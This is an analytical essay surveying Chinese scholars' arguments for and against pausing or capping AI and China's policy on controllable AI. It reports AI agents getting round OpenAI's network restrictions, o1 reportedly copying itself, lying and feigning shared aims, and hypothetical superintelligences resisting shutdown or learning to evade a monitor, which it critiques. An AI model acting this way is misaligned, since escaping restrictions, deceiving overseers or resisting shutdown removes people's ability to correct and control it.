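Zeng and three colleagues immediately asked people in China what they thought, using an online questionnaire that 566 people had answered by 4 April. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), from CLAI and CAIEG, two research centres where Zeng works, describes the survey.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.4% |
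| Pause research on all large models | 5.7% |
| Do not pause | 30.6% |
| A pause would not work | 29.5% |

Supporters of some kind of pause therefore outnumbered opponents by two and a half percentage points. The sample was not random, and the gap would mean little even in a random sample of that size. Some of the sceptics called the letter a show. Others said that nobody could really stop, or that large models were overrated and the worry was pointless.

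Almost 91 per cent of the respondents wanted a compulsory framework of ethics, safety and governance for every large model that serves the public, and so did 83 per cent of those who opposed the pause. The purpose of the pause was to write such rules. Most of the opponents evidently thought that people could write them while development continued, much as car makers added airbags in Liang Zheng's example, but Zeng thought the technology was moving too fast for that.

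By September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, was asking for more time than the letter had. He wrote that the industry should slow the growth of its models' abilities to gain one or two years for safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him within hours, according to 观察者网's *三大CEO呼吁AI“降速” 安全与发展的平衡之道* (2026) ("Three CEOs Call for AI to Slow Down"). Critics replied that slowing down benefits the leading companies and restricts those behind them.

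Whether they are right depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose the leading laboratory is at level 10 and a rival is at level 8, and each gains four levels a year. If both agree to gain only two, the rival is still two levels behind after a year and can no longer overtake by speeding up. If both instead agree to stop at level 10, the rival catches up in six months. The 2023 letter set a ceiling like this, so a Chinese laboratory had less reason to object to it than to Amodei's proposal.

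A company can also pause by itself when something specific goes wrong. On 1 October 2026, Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reported in *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* ("With Loss-of-Control Incidents Frequent, Does AI Need to Slow Down?") that OpenAI had suspended training of its newest model. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had used a flaw to get round network restrictions and reach an outside chatbot. Such a pause needs no treaty, and the company knows which fault to repair. But the company also decides when the repair is good enough, a decision the 2023 signatories wanted outsiders to check.

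Zeng has become more worried since 2023. In July of that year, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he told the United Nations Security Council that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that giving it one might take decades. If it does, even Amodei's two years would be far too short. By July 2026 Zeng held a chair at Renmin University in Beijing. That month he told the World Peace Forum that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI. According to 观察者网, he added that the risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction had always existed.

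Some of his evidence is weak. In a lecture described in Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi*, he said he knew of a real military case in which an AI system, ordered to eliminate its targets at all costs, tried to attack the officer who was stopping it. The story closely resembles one that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and soon corrected, saying it was a thought experiment.

Zeng also differs from Zhao in what he hopes superintelligence will be like. In February 2026 China Daily published English excerpts from Zeng's conversation with Peng Fei, which People's Daily had printed on 9 January. Zeng says that the current way of training models on human feedback will probably fail for a superintelligence, and that ideally it would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism of its own. Since he also holds that empathy requires a concept of "I", a safe superintelligence would apparently need a self,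 which Zhao would forbid. Zeng therefore has reason to prefer a delay to a cap, because a permanent ban on self-awareness would rule out the only kind of superintelligence he thinks people could trust. A delay would give them time to learn how to make it benevolent.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its next appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The statement avoids the problem of the fixed date by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It names no authority to enforce the prohibition or to decide when it should end.

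At least two prominent Chinese scholars signed the statement. The Future of Life Institute names Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner who joined the London meeting on cyberattacks, in its newsletter. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤), a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Both build or teach AI for a living, and neither belongs to the circle of philosophers and historians around Zhao and Liu. The newsletter also lists Peng Zhang, an AI company executive. The statement prompted Zeng's conversation with Peng Fei, in which Zeng concluded that it was better to slow down a little and lay a foundation for safety. He does not mention signing it in the English version.

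Whether the statement calls for a ban depends partly on how the word is used. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who signed the statement, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He regards it as a demand for adequate safety measures, like the demands governments make of other dangerous technologies. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the American senator announced legislation in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently and, separately, to pause advanced AI. Only the permanent ban would be a cap in the same sense as Zhao's. Under the statement, developers could in principle earn the right to continue.

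The prohibition would also differ from Zhao's in that it would limit how much a machine can do, whether or not it questions its own aims. The program that reads chest scans could master all of medicine, as long as it stayed within medicine. However, the organisers define the upper limit inconsistently. The preamble to the statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement requires only that it outperform them at most. A machine that surpassed everyone in science, law and programming but remained a poor judge of people might therefore be banned only under Hardin's definition.

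Even with an agreed definition, a laboratory would have difficulty obeying a ban on superintelligence, because it usually trains a general model and finds out afterwards what the model can do. To avoid creating a superintelligence even once, it would have to stop at some safe distance below, and somebody would have to choose that distance. Governments could use the computing power used in training as a rough guide, as the European Union already does to decide which general models carry extra duties. But they would have to keep lowering the limit, because better methods get more ability out of the same computing power every year.

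The first condition is a harder problem. Engineers agree that a new aircraft is safe largely because pilots have flown it, but nobody could test a superintelligence without breaking the prohibition. The consensus would have to come from theory and from tests on weaker systems. Scientists have a reason to distrust such tests, because Zeng warns that today's main training method will probably fail on a superintelligence, even if it works on every system they are allowed to build. The prohibition might therefore never end. Supporters can fairly answer that nobody should build a machine without first showing that it will be safe, which was also Liu's rule for dangerous technologies. But that answer makes a conditional prohibition much closer to a permanent one.

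Somebody would also have to declare that a consensus existed. Zeng mentions the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations General Assembly decided to establish in August 2025. The panel might be able to do this, though governments that wanted to go ahead would push for sympathetic members. The second condition is vaguer because the signatories do not say which public they mean. Hardin cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In Zeng's 2023 survey, 86 per cent of the Chinese respondents expected large models to be good for society. That survey was about chatbots, not superintelligence, but public consent may still be easier to get in some countries than in others. If each country could lift the prohibition for itself, it would last only until the public in one of them consented.

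In April 2026 Zeng and Xue Lan (薛澜), who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), joined a panel in Washington that Sanders chaired. According to I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), all four experts on the panel thought it plausible that people could lose control of advanced AI. In the transcript that I-AIIG published as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue nevertheless tells Sanders that regulators should act quickly and repair the gaps later, instead of always trying to be accurate and comprehensive. This approach is sensible if mistakes can be repaired, but it fits badly with the statement, whose signatories want a prohibition because they think the first serious mistake with superintelligence might be irreparable.

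### Wei Yidong and the imitation of mind

Wei Yidong (魏屹东) (2025), a philosopher at Shanxi University, argues in *人工智能发展如何抉择* ("How to Choose the Development of AI") that developers could also avoid dangerous machines by not wanting to build them. He classifies AI using the word *mei* (魅), which originally meant a spirit or demon and now also means charm. Modern science took the spirits out of nature, which Chinese writers call disenchantment (祛魅). Wei applies this idea to machines and distinguishes three kinds of AI.

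Disenchanted AI has no mind and only calculates. Re-enchanted AI (返魅) would have a real, conscious mind and could do whatever human thought can do. Wei places AI that imitates enchantment (拟魅) between the two. It behaves in some respects as if it had a mind but has none. A simple example is a companion chatbot that responds to sadness with apparent sympathy. Wei says such "as if" emotions can help treat people with psychological troubles.

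Wei doubts that engineers could produce a real mind anyway, because two gaps separate machines from people. One is biological, since human intelligence grew out of genes and bodies that a silicon machine lacks. The other is cultural, and he thinks it is even harder to close. He argues that people differ little genetically from some other animals, so culture must account for much of the difference in intelligence, and that no single machine can acquire a culture by itself. He thinks trying to build a mind would probably produce a zombie that acts but has no mind. He makes a pun of this, because the Chinese words for "chip" and "mind" sound the same.

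The argument from culture is weaker now that language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which is a large part of human culture. Wei could say that a model learns the words without living what they describe, but then it lacks experience rather than culture. His conclusion is also inconsistent. Early in the paper he expects attempts at machine consciousness to fail, but later, after describing how groups of AI systems could learn from one another as people do in societies, he writes that artificial consciousness is very likely achievable.

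In his last paragraph, Wei says that imitation is enough, or that engineers could instead join specialised systems into a so-called general AI. He sees "no need" (没有必要) to make conscious AI, which he says would very probably bring people greater trouble once it had self-awareness. He wants people to be highly vigilant about it and to restrict it strictly when necessary. Wei thus recommends stopping at the intermediate kind, and near the beginning he says that all present and future AI should follow the strategy of imitation. But this is advice about what to aim for. He does not propose a law against conscious machines, or say what would make restrictions necessary or who would impose them. He also calls the dream of a real machine mind worth affirming, because AI without ideals would lose its motive to develop.

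Laboratories that took this advice would close projects that aim to create consciousness, but few others. Wei's intermediate kind includes chips that imitate how nerve cells fire, and he reports the claim that such systems could achieve true general AI. His limit would therefore allow the general system that Zhao now wants people to do without. But Wei uses "mind" to cover felt experience as well as self-awareness, so he would discourage a machine that suffered but never questioned its orders, which Zhao's ban would allow.

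Existing systems are also hard to place on one side or the other of Wei's lines. He writes that all current AI is, strictly speaking, disenchanted, but then places machine perception at the low end of the intermediate range and later calls today's text-generating models imitations of enchantment. He describes the range as continuous, with human-like thinking at the end nearest to real mind, so an engineer could move along it by small improvements without deciding to make a conscious machine. No test could show her that she had made one. Wei admits that people could judge a machine's consciousness only from its behaviour, and a perfect imitation behaves exactly like a conscious machine.

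In a footnote to his paper, Wei cites news reports that OpenAI's o1 model had copied itself and lied, and that in tests it pretended to share its developers' aims as much as 37 per cent of the time. He takes this as a warning that a future general AI might hide its abilities and escape human control. But he considers systems like o1 mindless, which makes these reports the most damaging evidence against limiting AI only at the point where it would have a mind. If a mindless machine can deceive the people in charge of it, developers could follow his advice completely and still face the dangers he hopes to avoid.

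He does mention one safeguard that might apply to such a machine. Borrowing from another writer, he suggests that a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can secretly alter, could help people check and control what AI systems do. A reliable record would help investigators after a deception but would not prevent one, and it would miss anything a machine did outside the recorded system.

### Wang and Zhang's intelligent knife

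Wang Qian and Zhang Wei think people can decide against a machine even if it isn't dangerous. Their main example comes from the *Zhuangzi*, in which a cook named Ding cuts up an ox so skilfully that his blade passes through the gaps between the joints and never grows dull. They imagine an "intelligent knife" (智能刀) that sees every bone and sinew and does the job faster and more cleanly than Ding can, and ask why anyone should make it.

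Some of their reasons are practical. The knife would be very expensive to buy and repair, and to keep it busy, people would have to bring cattle from all over the country to one slaughterhouse and then send the meat back out. The other reasons concern the cook, whose work gives him pleasure and keeps him healthy. Wang and Zhang similarly ask whether a man whose farm is run entirely by AI is still a farmer, and whether he will have to go to a gym.

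Wang and Zhang draw from the story the principle that the Way should govern technique (以道驭术). The knife is an improvement if one considers only the worker, the tool and the material. They want their assessors to consider society, nature, morals and health as well.

Wang and Zhang think people should keep work that uses their abilities, although machines may take over labour that damages health. They also want people to keep their natural faculties, which they think can decline so gradually that nobody notices until it is too late to recover them. They mention children's eyesight and warn against robot teachers or carers that replace human contact. For the sake of fairness, they ask designers to provide for people who cannot keep up with new technology. They advise assessors that something is probably wrong if a new product clearly benefits the company while its users gain little and must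 keep handing over personal information and promising not to hold the company responsible.

The fourth matter is how culture is passed on. Wang and Zhang recall the American philosopher Carl Mitcham's remark that a child learning calligraphy with a brush seems to hold the hands of her ancestors. They ask whose hand she would be holding if someone gave her an AI brush that writes beautifully by itself. A computer can store every masterpiece of calligraphy, but a person learns to write one by practising, usually with a teacher.

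They reject the fear that machines will rebel, and none of this depends on it. They argue that AI imitates only some functions of the left half of the brain, which they equate with slow, deliberate thinking, while intuition and imagination belong to the right half and to older structures beneath. They take the distinction between slow and fast thinking from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who did not assign the two to different halves of the brain. Many AI researchers would also compare AI to fast thinking instead. Neural networks first succeeded at quick recognition, such as naming the object in a photograph, and had trouble with long chains of reasoning. A machine also does not need human intuition to escape control, as agents had shown by getting round OpenAI's network restrictions.

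Assessors who used only the four tests could approve something dangerous. For example, a laboratory might want a system that improves its own training program and runs only on the laboratory's computers. The system would put few people out of work at first, and it would not harm anyone's eyesight or interrupt a tradition. But Wang Yanyu would list it among the routes to a machine that forms its own goals. Wang and Zhang could easily add a fifth test for loss of control, but they see no need for one.

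If the knife became cheap and every village had one, the objections about cost and transport would disappear, leaving only the objection based on the value of the work itself. Cook Ding loves his work, but many people who cut meat in factories have sore wrists and would gladly give it up. Wang and Zhang's exception for harmful labour would let those people use the knife. The assessors therefore could not settle the matter by stopping its development, because the same invention would be right in a meat factory and wrong in Ding's kitchen.

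The assessors would also be deciding for other people what counts as good work. Wang and Zhang expect engineers, managers and officials to lean towards a technology's benefits, and scholars and the public to lean towards morals but miss the technical point, so they want both engineers and ethicists among the assessors. They also say that the people affected must take part in supervision. If butchers had seats on the board, it might approve the knife that the philosophers would refuse, or refuse a cheap knife to protect jobs.

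General models make advance assessment even harder. The knife and the brush each do one thing, so a board can consider them separately. A company that trains a large language model produces a tutor, a companion, a programmer and a diagnostic assistant at once, and the board cannot stop the companion before development without stopping the other three. It could require the company to block certain uses afterwards, and Wang and Zhang want continuing review, with measures such as compulsory breaks for young people who read on screens. But those are rules about how people use AI. To limit development, the board would have to refuse the general model and so lose the medical help that Wang and Zhang consider necessary.

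## Chinese philosophers who reject a cap

Most of the scholars who want to limit AI assume that people should stay in charge of their machines, but several other Chinese philosophers do not. Some would accept a conscious machine as an equal. Others expect machines smarter than people to arrive anyway, and want to work out in advance how to live with them.

### Conscious machines as descendants

Zhai Zhenming (翟振明) and Peng Xiaoyun (彭晓芸) (2016), of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, argue in *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How Will 'Strong AI' Change the World?") that an ordinary computer cannot be conscious, however well it imitates the brain's network of nerve cells. In their view, AlphaGo learns only metaphorically. Such a program may well pass the Turing test, but they say this has nothing to do with having experiences or meaning what it says. They look to quantum mechanics to explain consciousness,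 and think a machine that doesn't use it will always be a tool. Most brain scientists doubt that quantum effects play any such part in thinking.

On this view, existing machines can get out of control only in the way that aircraft, dams and nuclear plants can. Zhai and Peng would not close any line of research, but they still want caution. They ask that AI be developed openly, so that a few people with power or capital cannot monopolise it and secretly use it against everyone else's freedom. They also want philosophers, artists and social scientists to take part and point out moral problems early.

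Zhao agrees that machines without self-awareness stay under control, so a defender of his cap can accept this part of the argument. But it faces the same objection that Wang Yanyu's examples raise against Zhao, which is that a program can get out of control without having feelings. A program also differs from a broken dam in that it can copy itself elsewhere.

Zhai and Peng disagree with Zhao about machines that really are conscious. They say that such a machine would be a person, with the same rights, moral standing and dignity as any human. Like parents, people would have brought a new subject into existence without designing its individual traits. Zhai and Peng therefore think it most reasonable to accept these beings as humanity's descendants and regard their creation as a new way of reproducing. If the machines eventually replaced their makers, they argue, that would be a leap in human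 evolution and not a disaster. Even a successful rebellion would only be another of history's many conquests of some people by others.

In 2017 an engineer asked Yu Hai, the sociologist who chaired the Shanghai debate, about a similar prediction by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that inorganic beings would succeed organic ones. In his answer, which Wenhui Bao printed, Yu said the prediction assumed machines would have consciousness, but so far they had only intelligence. He said they might learn what people like but not why anyone loves *Hamlet*. He could not say whether somebody could one day give them a human "heart". But he thought the decision whether to do so would concern humanity's survival, and he trusted people not to let their creation end them.

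Yu expressed confidence more than he gave an argument, but a defender of the cap has a better and sound reply. A couple who would love any child they had can still decide not to have one without wronging anyone. Similarly, Zhai and Peng describe how people should treat conscious machines if they ever exist, which is no reason to make them. A country could ban building such machines and still give full rights to one built illegally, just as a ban on human cloning does not deprive a clone of human rights.

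The comparison with conquest also does little to support Zhai and Peng's argument. Humanity survived past conquests, but the conquered generally saw them as catastrophes. Parents who expect their children to outlive them don't expect to be overthrown by them.

Zhai and Peng suspect that the fear of replacement is a private sentiment that people mistake for a valid value judgement. Zhao's objection to creating one's own ruler is more general, since a conscious machine could refuse to build its successor on the same grounds. But the objection works only against a machine far more capable than its makers. Zhao has much less to say against a conscious machine of ordinary human ability, which is mostly what Zhai and Peng describe.

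Their analogy also depends on the makers not shaping the machine's character. Companies now train their models to have particular characters and values, so a conscious machine built today would be much less like a child than Zhai and Peng supposed.

### A society of several intelligences

Wang Xiaoyang (王晓阳) and Ma Xun (马迅) (2023), of Xiamen University, reject the idea that computers cannot be conscious. In *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* ("From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society"), they answer three groups of objections.

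Some critics say that programmers can't write felt experience into a program. Wang and Ma reply that this is unnecessary, because a neural network acquires its abilities by learning. They also borrow from functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, in the same way that a mousetrap is anything that catches mice, whatever it is made of. If pain is the state that injury causes and that leads to avoidance, then a human brain, a dog's brain or a suitable computer could all have it.

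Other critics say that human knowledge does not consist of rules, since a cyclist can ride without being able to say how. Wang and Ma answer that this was a problem for older programs, which manipulated symbols one step at a time, but that neural networks work in parallel and may acquire something like intuition. The American philosopher John Searle argued that a program only shuffles symbols and does not know what they mean. Wang and Ma suggest that a robot that could connect spoken words with the things around it and with its own plans ought to count as understanding them.

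These replies make it hard to assume that a machine could never be conscious, though they do not prove that one will be, and functionalism has many opponents.

Wang and Ma then argue, oddly, that super-AI is possible but human-level general AI is not, because people could never draw a clear line between human intelligence and an artificial intelligence just like it. They imagine a virus so deadly that people survive only by having their brains moved into dogs, after which nobody could say with confidence what separates a human from a dog. Super-AI avoids this problem, they say, because it would be obviously different, as a completely bald man is obviously bald. But things can still lie near a vague boundary, as half-bald men do, and a machine that nobody could tell from a human mind would seem to have achieved general AI.

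Wang and Ma conclude that super-AI will inevitably appear because it is possible and because the American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts a singularity in 2045. For anyone deciding about a cap, this is the weakest step in their argument. Wang and Zhang insist that people should not always do what they can, and people have refrained from many things they could do. If Wang and Ma are right that a conscious machine is possible, there is more reason to ban it.

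Wang and Ma expect one of two kinds of society. In a "single-intelligence society", only one advanced kind of being exists at a time, and each new kind destroys and replaces the last. They describe this as the law of the jungle and a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. In a "multi-intelligence society", several kinds live together in a positive-sum game, in which all of them can gain. They list nine possible members, including genetically enhanced humans, cyborgs, robots, swarms like ant colonies, and beings that exist only in virtual worlds. Wang and Ma argue that people should try to bring about the second kind of society because they would have no advantage over super-AI in the first.

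Wang and Ma say that evolutionary theory and game theory show how this harmony is possible. But they give no payoffs, and cooperation can be unstable even in a positive-sum game. Suppose people and a super-AI each gain 10 points a year by cooperating, but if the super-AI seizes everything, it gains 12 and people lose 10. Cooperation produces a total of 20 points rather than 2, but the super-AI still gains more by seizing everything.

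Game theorists usually say that selfish parties cooperate because they will meet again. If the super-AI stopped cooperating and people could fight back, holding it to 4 points a year afterwards, it would gain 2 points in the first year and lose 6 in every later one, so a super-AI with any patience would cooperate. If people could not fight back, it would gain 2 points every year. The harmony therefore depends on people having some way to resist or something the machine needs, but Wang and Ma define super-AI as far beyond the best human minds.

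Evolution gives examples of both outcomes. Bees and flowers have long depended on each other because each supplies what the other lacks. Several human species once shared the earth, but only ours is left.

A defender of the cap can say that the safest way to avoid a contest with super-AI is not to create it. That argument holds unless Wang and Ma can say what people could offer a super-AI. Strangely, Zhao himself has suggested that people could offer ideas. If he is right, a super-AI has a reason to keep people alive, though not necessarily to give them a say.

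Wang and Ma base their argument about moral standing on Searle's account of social facts, in which a declaration can create the fact it describes, as when an official pronounces two people married. They argue that humans have moral standing because they are self-aware and declare that they have it, so a self-aware machine could do the same from the moment it exists. But Searle's account also requires other people to accept the declaration, so a man who proclaims himself king is not a king if he has no subjects. The machine's standing would therefore depend on whether people recognised it, and those people could decide beforehand not to build it.

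Their advice is more cautious than the theory. They want governments to legislate quickly and set "necessary limits" on AI development, and independent committees to review it as medical ethics committees review research. They also want developers to give machines compassion and as much human wisdom and consciousness as possible, which they believe would very probably prevent extinction or enslavement. In the long run, they think people should stop insisting that AI only obey, and should guide its development instead of blocking it.

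Zhao warns against giving machines human values and feelings, so the two sides cannot both be right on this point. Wang and Ma do not explain why a machine with human consciousness would acquire human compassion but not human ambition, though Zhao has no proof that it would acquire the ambition. But the makers would find out only after building the machine, and Wang and Ma do not say how the makers could undo a mistake.

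### Yang Qingfeng's robots that may evolve

Yang Qingfeng doesn't want AI development to stop at any of the breaks he identifies in it. When Xinmin Weekly, a Shanghai magazine, asked him about humanoid robots in March 2025, he said that people should not regard them purely as tools but as a "potential other" (潜在的他者). He said makers should firmly fix some basic values and settle how far a robot may interact with people and what rights it has, but should not restrict its capacity to evolve and should leave it some room to learn without supervision.

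In the same interview he said that a robot that pursued its goals to extremes might become a superintelligent agent, come to fear being switched off, try to preserve itself, and finally harm people out of resentment. He also said that technical practice could go slowly, provided philosophical thinking went first.

An obvious objection is that Yang cannot have both firm values and unrestricted evolution. Basic values that a robot can change by learning are not firm, and makers who prevent such changes restrict its evolution where it matters most. Yang could answer that he means to let the robot's skills evolve freely while keeping its values fixed, which is sensible for a robot that looks after old people. But Zhao would allow very nearly the same thing, a machine that may improve in every way except by revising its basic aims, so on that reading Yang has not rejected the cap.

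Yang goes further in his 2025 paper, where he sees some degree of subjecthood in RT-2, a Google DeepMind system for controlling robots, because it could work out what object would serve as a makeshift hammer. A defender of the cap would point out that the robot chose only the means to a goal someone else had set.

Yang proposes that people and superintelligence make a contract because, he says, humans and machines do not by nature harm each other and both develop better by interacting. His evidence for the second claim is that people's health, intelligence and standard of living have improved. People have gained from AI, but they gained from tools, and those gains do not show what a superintelligence would gain from people or whether it would keep a bargain.

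Yang discusses Zhao by name, unlike Zhai and Peng or Wang and Ma. He expects Zhao's self-destruct program to fail and prefers an AI that takes humanity as its highest purpose and switches itself off when people ask. He compares such a shutdown to human self-sacrifice. But an AI devoted to people's good might refuse to switch off because of that devotion, as a surgeon would refuse an order to leave in the middle of an operation. Yang himself says a superintelligence facing shutdown might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of it.

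Yang ends with the story of Abraham, who was ready to sacrifice his son because he trusted God. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard used the story as an example of a leap of faith. Yang suggests that people can trust ordinary AI conditionally but may have no choice but to trust superintelligence unconditionally. This supports Zhao's cap as well as any of Zhao's own arguments, because people can still decide whether to build a superintelligence, a choice Abraham did not have about God.

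### The contract and how it would settle a conflict

Yang and a team of philosophers developed the contract in a report for the World AI Conference in July 2026, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"). Yang and colleagues (2026) want a contract that people and machines keep because it helps them live well, unlike the contracts that weak parties make out of fear and abandon once they are strong. The contract would also entitle the public to blame a system, and the company behind it, for breaking the terms.

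Yang and colleagues start from the case of an American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself two months later. His father is suing Google. Yang and colleagues see the danger in the relationship between the man and the program, not in a technical fault. Whatever the court decides, this kind of harm is a problem for anyone who relies on a cap at self-awareness, because the cap would still allow such chatbots.

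The contract would deal with a conflict between rules in five steps:

1. A monitoring program compares how well the working AI predicts each piece of incoming text with how well a carefully calibrated reference model does. It adds up the differences and treats the total as a measure of moral "friction".
2. If the total exceeds a limit that people have set, the AI stops acting on its own, and a second program examines the case using explicit logic.
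3. The second program looks for contradictory orders. An AI might have to break down a door to save someone inside, and also have to leave the door alone because it is private property. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the program marks the order as both true and false and isolates it. It then tries to show that the two rules serve the same higher purpose.
4. If it cannot, the AI remains suspended, and a small language model explains the problem in plain words to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public.
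5. The committee decides, and its ruling becomes a new rule in the system.

Yang and colleagues would begin with hospitals and finance, try the system in a few countries after six months and extend it worldwide within three years. They want it to detect at least 90 per cent of conflicts.

The first step probably would not do so. The monitor measures how badly a model predicts text, and text can be hard to predict because it is in a rare dialect. A malicious request in ordinary words may be very easy to predict. A long, affectionate conversation with a lonely man may be too, in which case the monitor would miss the harm that Yang and colleagues start from. The sample code sets the limit at 0.5, so if the working AI did worse than the reference model by only 0.01 for each word or part of a word, it would exceed the limit after 51 of them.

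Suspending action is also a choice with consequences. If a house is on fire and an AI waits outside for a committee to decide what it should do, it has in effect chosen to protect the door rather than break it down to get inside.

A defender of the cap could accept this procedure, perhaps with a faster committee, because it lets people make the final decision. But the procedure suits an AI that is still a tool. A self-aware super-AI could question the committee's rules as well as its own, and if Zhao is right, it would delete them. Even an AI without self-awareness might learn which actions set off the monitor and avoid them.

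For superintelligence itself, Yang and colleagues instead describe an "ethicist AI" (伦理学家AI) that would look for clusters in people's moral judgements. If people of different cultures all condemn theft, it would treat that as common ground. If they divide into two camps over abortion, it would leave room for both. Where two legitimate claims conflicted, it would look for a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement that no party can improve for itself by changing its own behaviour alone. For example, doctors might treat the young first in 80 per cent of cases and the old first in the rest, and the young would owe the old some service later. Yang and colleagues do not derive these percentages from anything. Such an equilibrium also depends on what each party can do to the others, so a very powerful machine could get terms that strongly favour it.

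The ethicist AI would regularly test the contract against extreme events, such as contact with aliens, and call a convention if the contract failed. Enhanced humans, people who refused enhancement, holders of the system's encryption keys and the superintelligence would all take part, with equal votes. Yang and colleagues argue that unequal votes would make the contract a command, which people would be too weak to enforce.

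This contradicts the five steps, in which a human committee has the final decision. Equal votes would not solve the enforcement problem either, since a party strong enough to ignore a command can also ignore an election. A program can also copy itself, so the superintelligence could quickly outvote humanity if each copy had a vote. If all the copies shared one vote, it would lose every vote that mattered to it and would have to accept the results.

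Yang and colleagues concede much of this. They write that people who put a superintelligence in a cage may soon find the cage open, and that people who sign a contract with one may find that it can reinterpret every line. They prefer the contract because the parties can revise it. But both options assume that a superintelligence already exists. Zhao proposes not building one, and Yang and colleagues' only argument against this is that they expect such machines to arrive.

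Yang and colleagues even supply a story that favours a cap. In the *Han Feizi* (韩非子), a classic of the third century BC, the physician Bian Que tells a duke that he has a slight illness under the skin. The duke feels well and sends him away. The illness moves into the flesh and then the stomach, and when it reaches the marrow Bian Que flees, because nobody can cure it. Yang and colleagues conclude that governance should follow a risk as it grows, with ethical guidance for an illness under the skin, stronger measures as it goes deeper, and the law once it is in the marrow, although in the story treatment is useless by then.

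## What the Chinese government means by controllable AI

The Chinese government wants AI to be controllable (可控), by which officials mean roughly that people can direct, correct and stop an AI system. In the documents it has published on AI since 2017, it has neither proposed a contract with machines nor banned any kind of machine. None of the scholars who want to limit AI would object to controllability, but most think it is not enough.

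"Controllable" has other meanings in Chinese technology policy. Officials who call a chip "independent and controllable" (自主可控) mean that no foreign supplier can cut China off from it. Officials also want to control what AI products lead the public to believe. A chatbot that ran on Chinese chips and repeated only approved opinions would meet both demands but might still escape its makers' control.

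### Control over use in the 2017 plan

The *New Generation AI Development Plan* is dated 8 July 2017, the day of the Shanghai debate, but the State Council, China's cabinet, did not publish it until 20 July. Jiang Xiaoyuan and Lin Longnian therefore could not have quoted it when they argued about whether China could risk stopping.

In the plan, the State Council promises to "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development" of AI (确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展). Later, it says more specifically that China should lead in theory, hold the commanding heights in technology, and be "safe and controllable in application" (应用上安全可控). The demand for control therefore applies to how people use AI, while theory and technology may advance as far as scientists can take them. Jiang wanted to stop dangerous technologies earlier, at the research stage.

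The research programme includes mathematical models of general AI, computers that work like brains, and "hybrid" systems whose learning and thinking would be near or above the human level (接近或超过人类智能水平). A hybrid system keeps a person "in the loop" (人在回路), so the person and the machine would reach that level together. The State Council set no level at which researchers should stop. It encouraged scientists to explore freely and promised to support original work that their colleagues doubted, whereas Liu Yidong would make scientists apply for a licence.

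Officials had considered some of the scholars' worries. They named employment as the main near-term concern and social ethics as the main long-term one. They wanted supervision to begin with the design of algorithms, and they listed "robot alienation" (机器人异化) among the problems countries should study together. They did not define the phrase, which presumably refers to robots becoming something their makers never intended.

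The following year Tan Tieniu (谭铁牛) lectured on AI to the standing committee of the national legislature. He was deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Liu Yidong and Wang Yanyu work. In *The Innovative Development and Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Tan, 2018), he called human-level intelligence in every area the "grand ultimate goal of AI". He warned against pursuing it too directly, but only because unrealistic goals had led to disappointment and slumps in the past.

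### A right to stop the machine

In June 2019 the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, a government-appointed committee of experts chaired by Xue Lan and including Zeng Yi, published eight principles in its *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. Under the fifth, "Safety and Controllability" (安全可控), developers should continuously improve the transparency, reliability and controllability of their systems. Controllability here is a matter of degree, and the committee set no minimum. It also asked for continuing research into the risks of a "higher level of AI in the future".

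The same committee went further in its *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* (2021). The norms give people the right to decline a service that uses AI, to stop interacting with it whenever they like, and to "suspend the operation of an AI system at any time" (有权随时中止人工智能系统的运行). They also require everyone concerned to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下).

The committee did not say who has the right to suspend a system. If everybody had it, a passer-by could switch off the program that runs a hospital's ventilators. If only the owner had it, a passenger in a driverless bus would have to ask the bus company to stop it. The owner of a system that had copied itself elsewhere would also still have the right to stop it, but not the ability. The words about permanent human control cover this case, because they require someone to ensure that people stay in control.

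The norms also ask researchers not to do AI research that violates ethics. This is the closest the committee came to putting any research off limits, but it left researchers to apply the rule to themselves. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an American translation, notes that the document contains no means of enforcement or punishments.

### Ethics reviews with penalties

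In September 2023, ten bodies issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Trial)* (2023), binding rules that took effect that December. The ten, all named in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), include the science ministry, a committee of the Central Military Commission, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where Zhao works.

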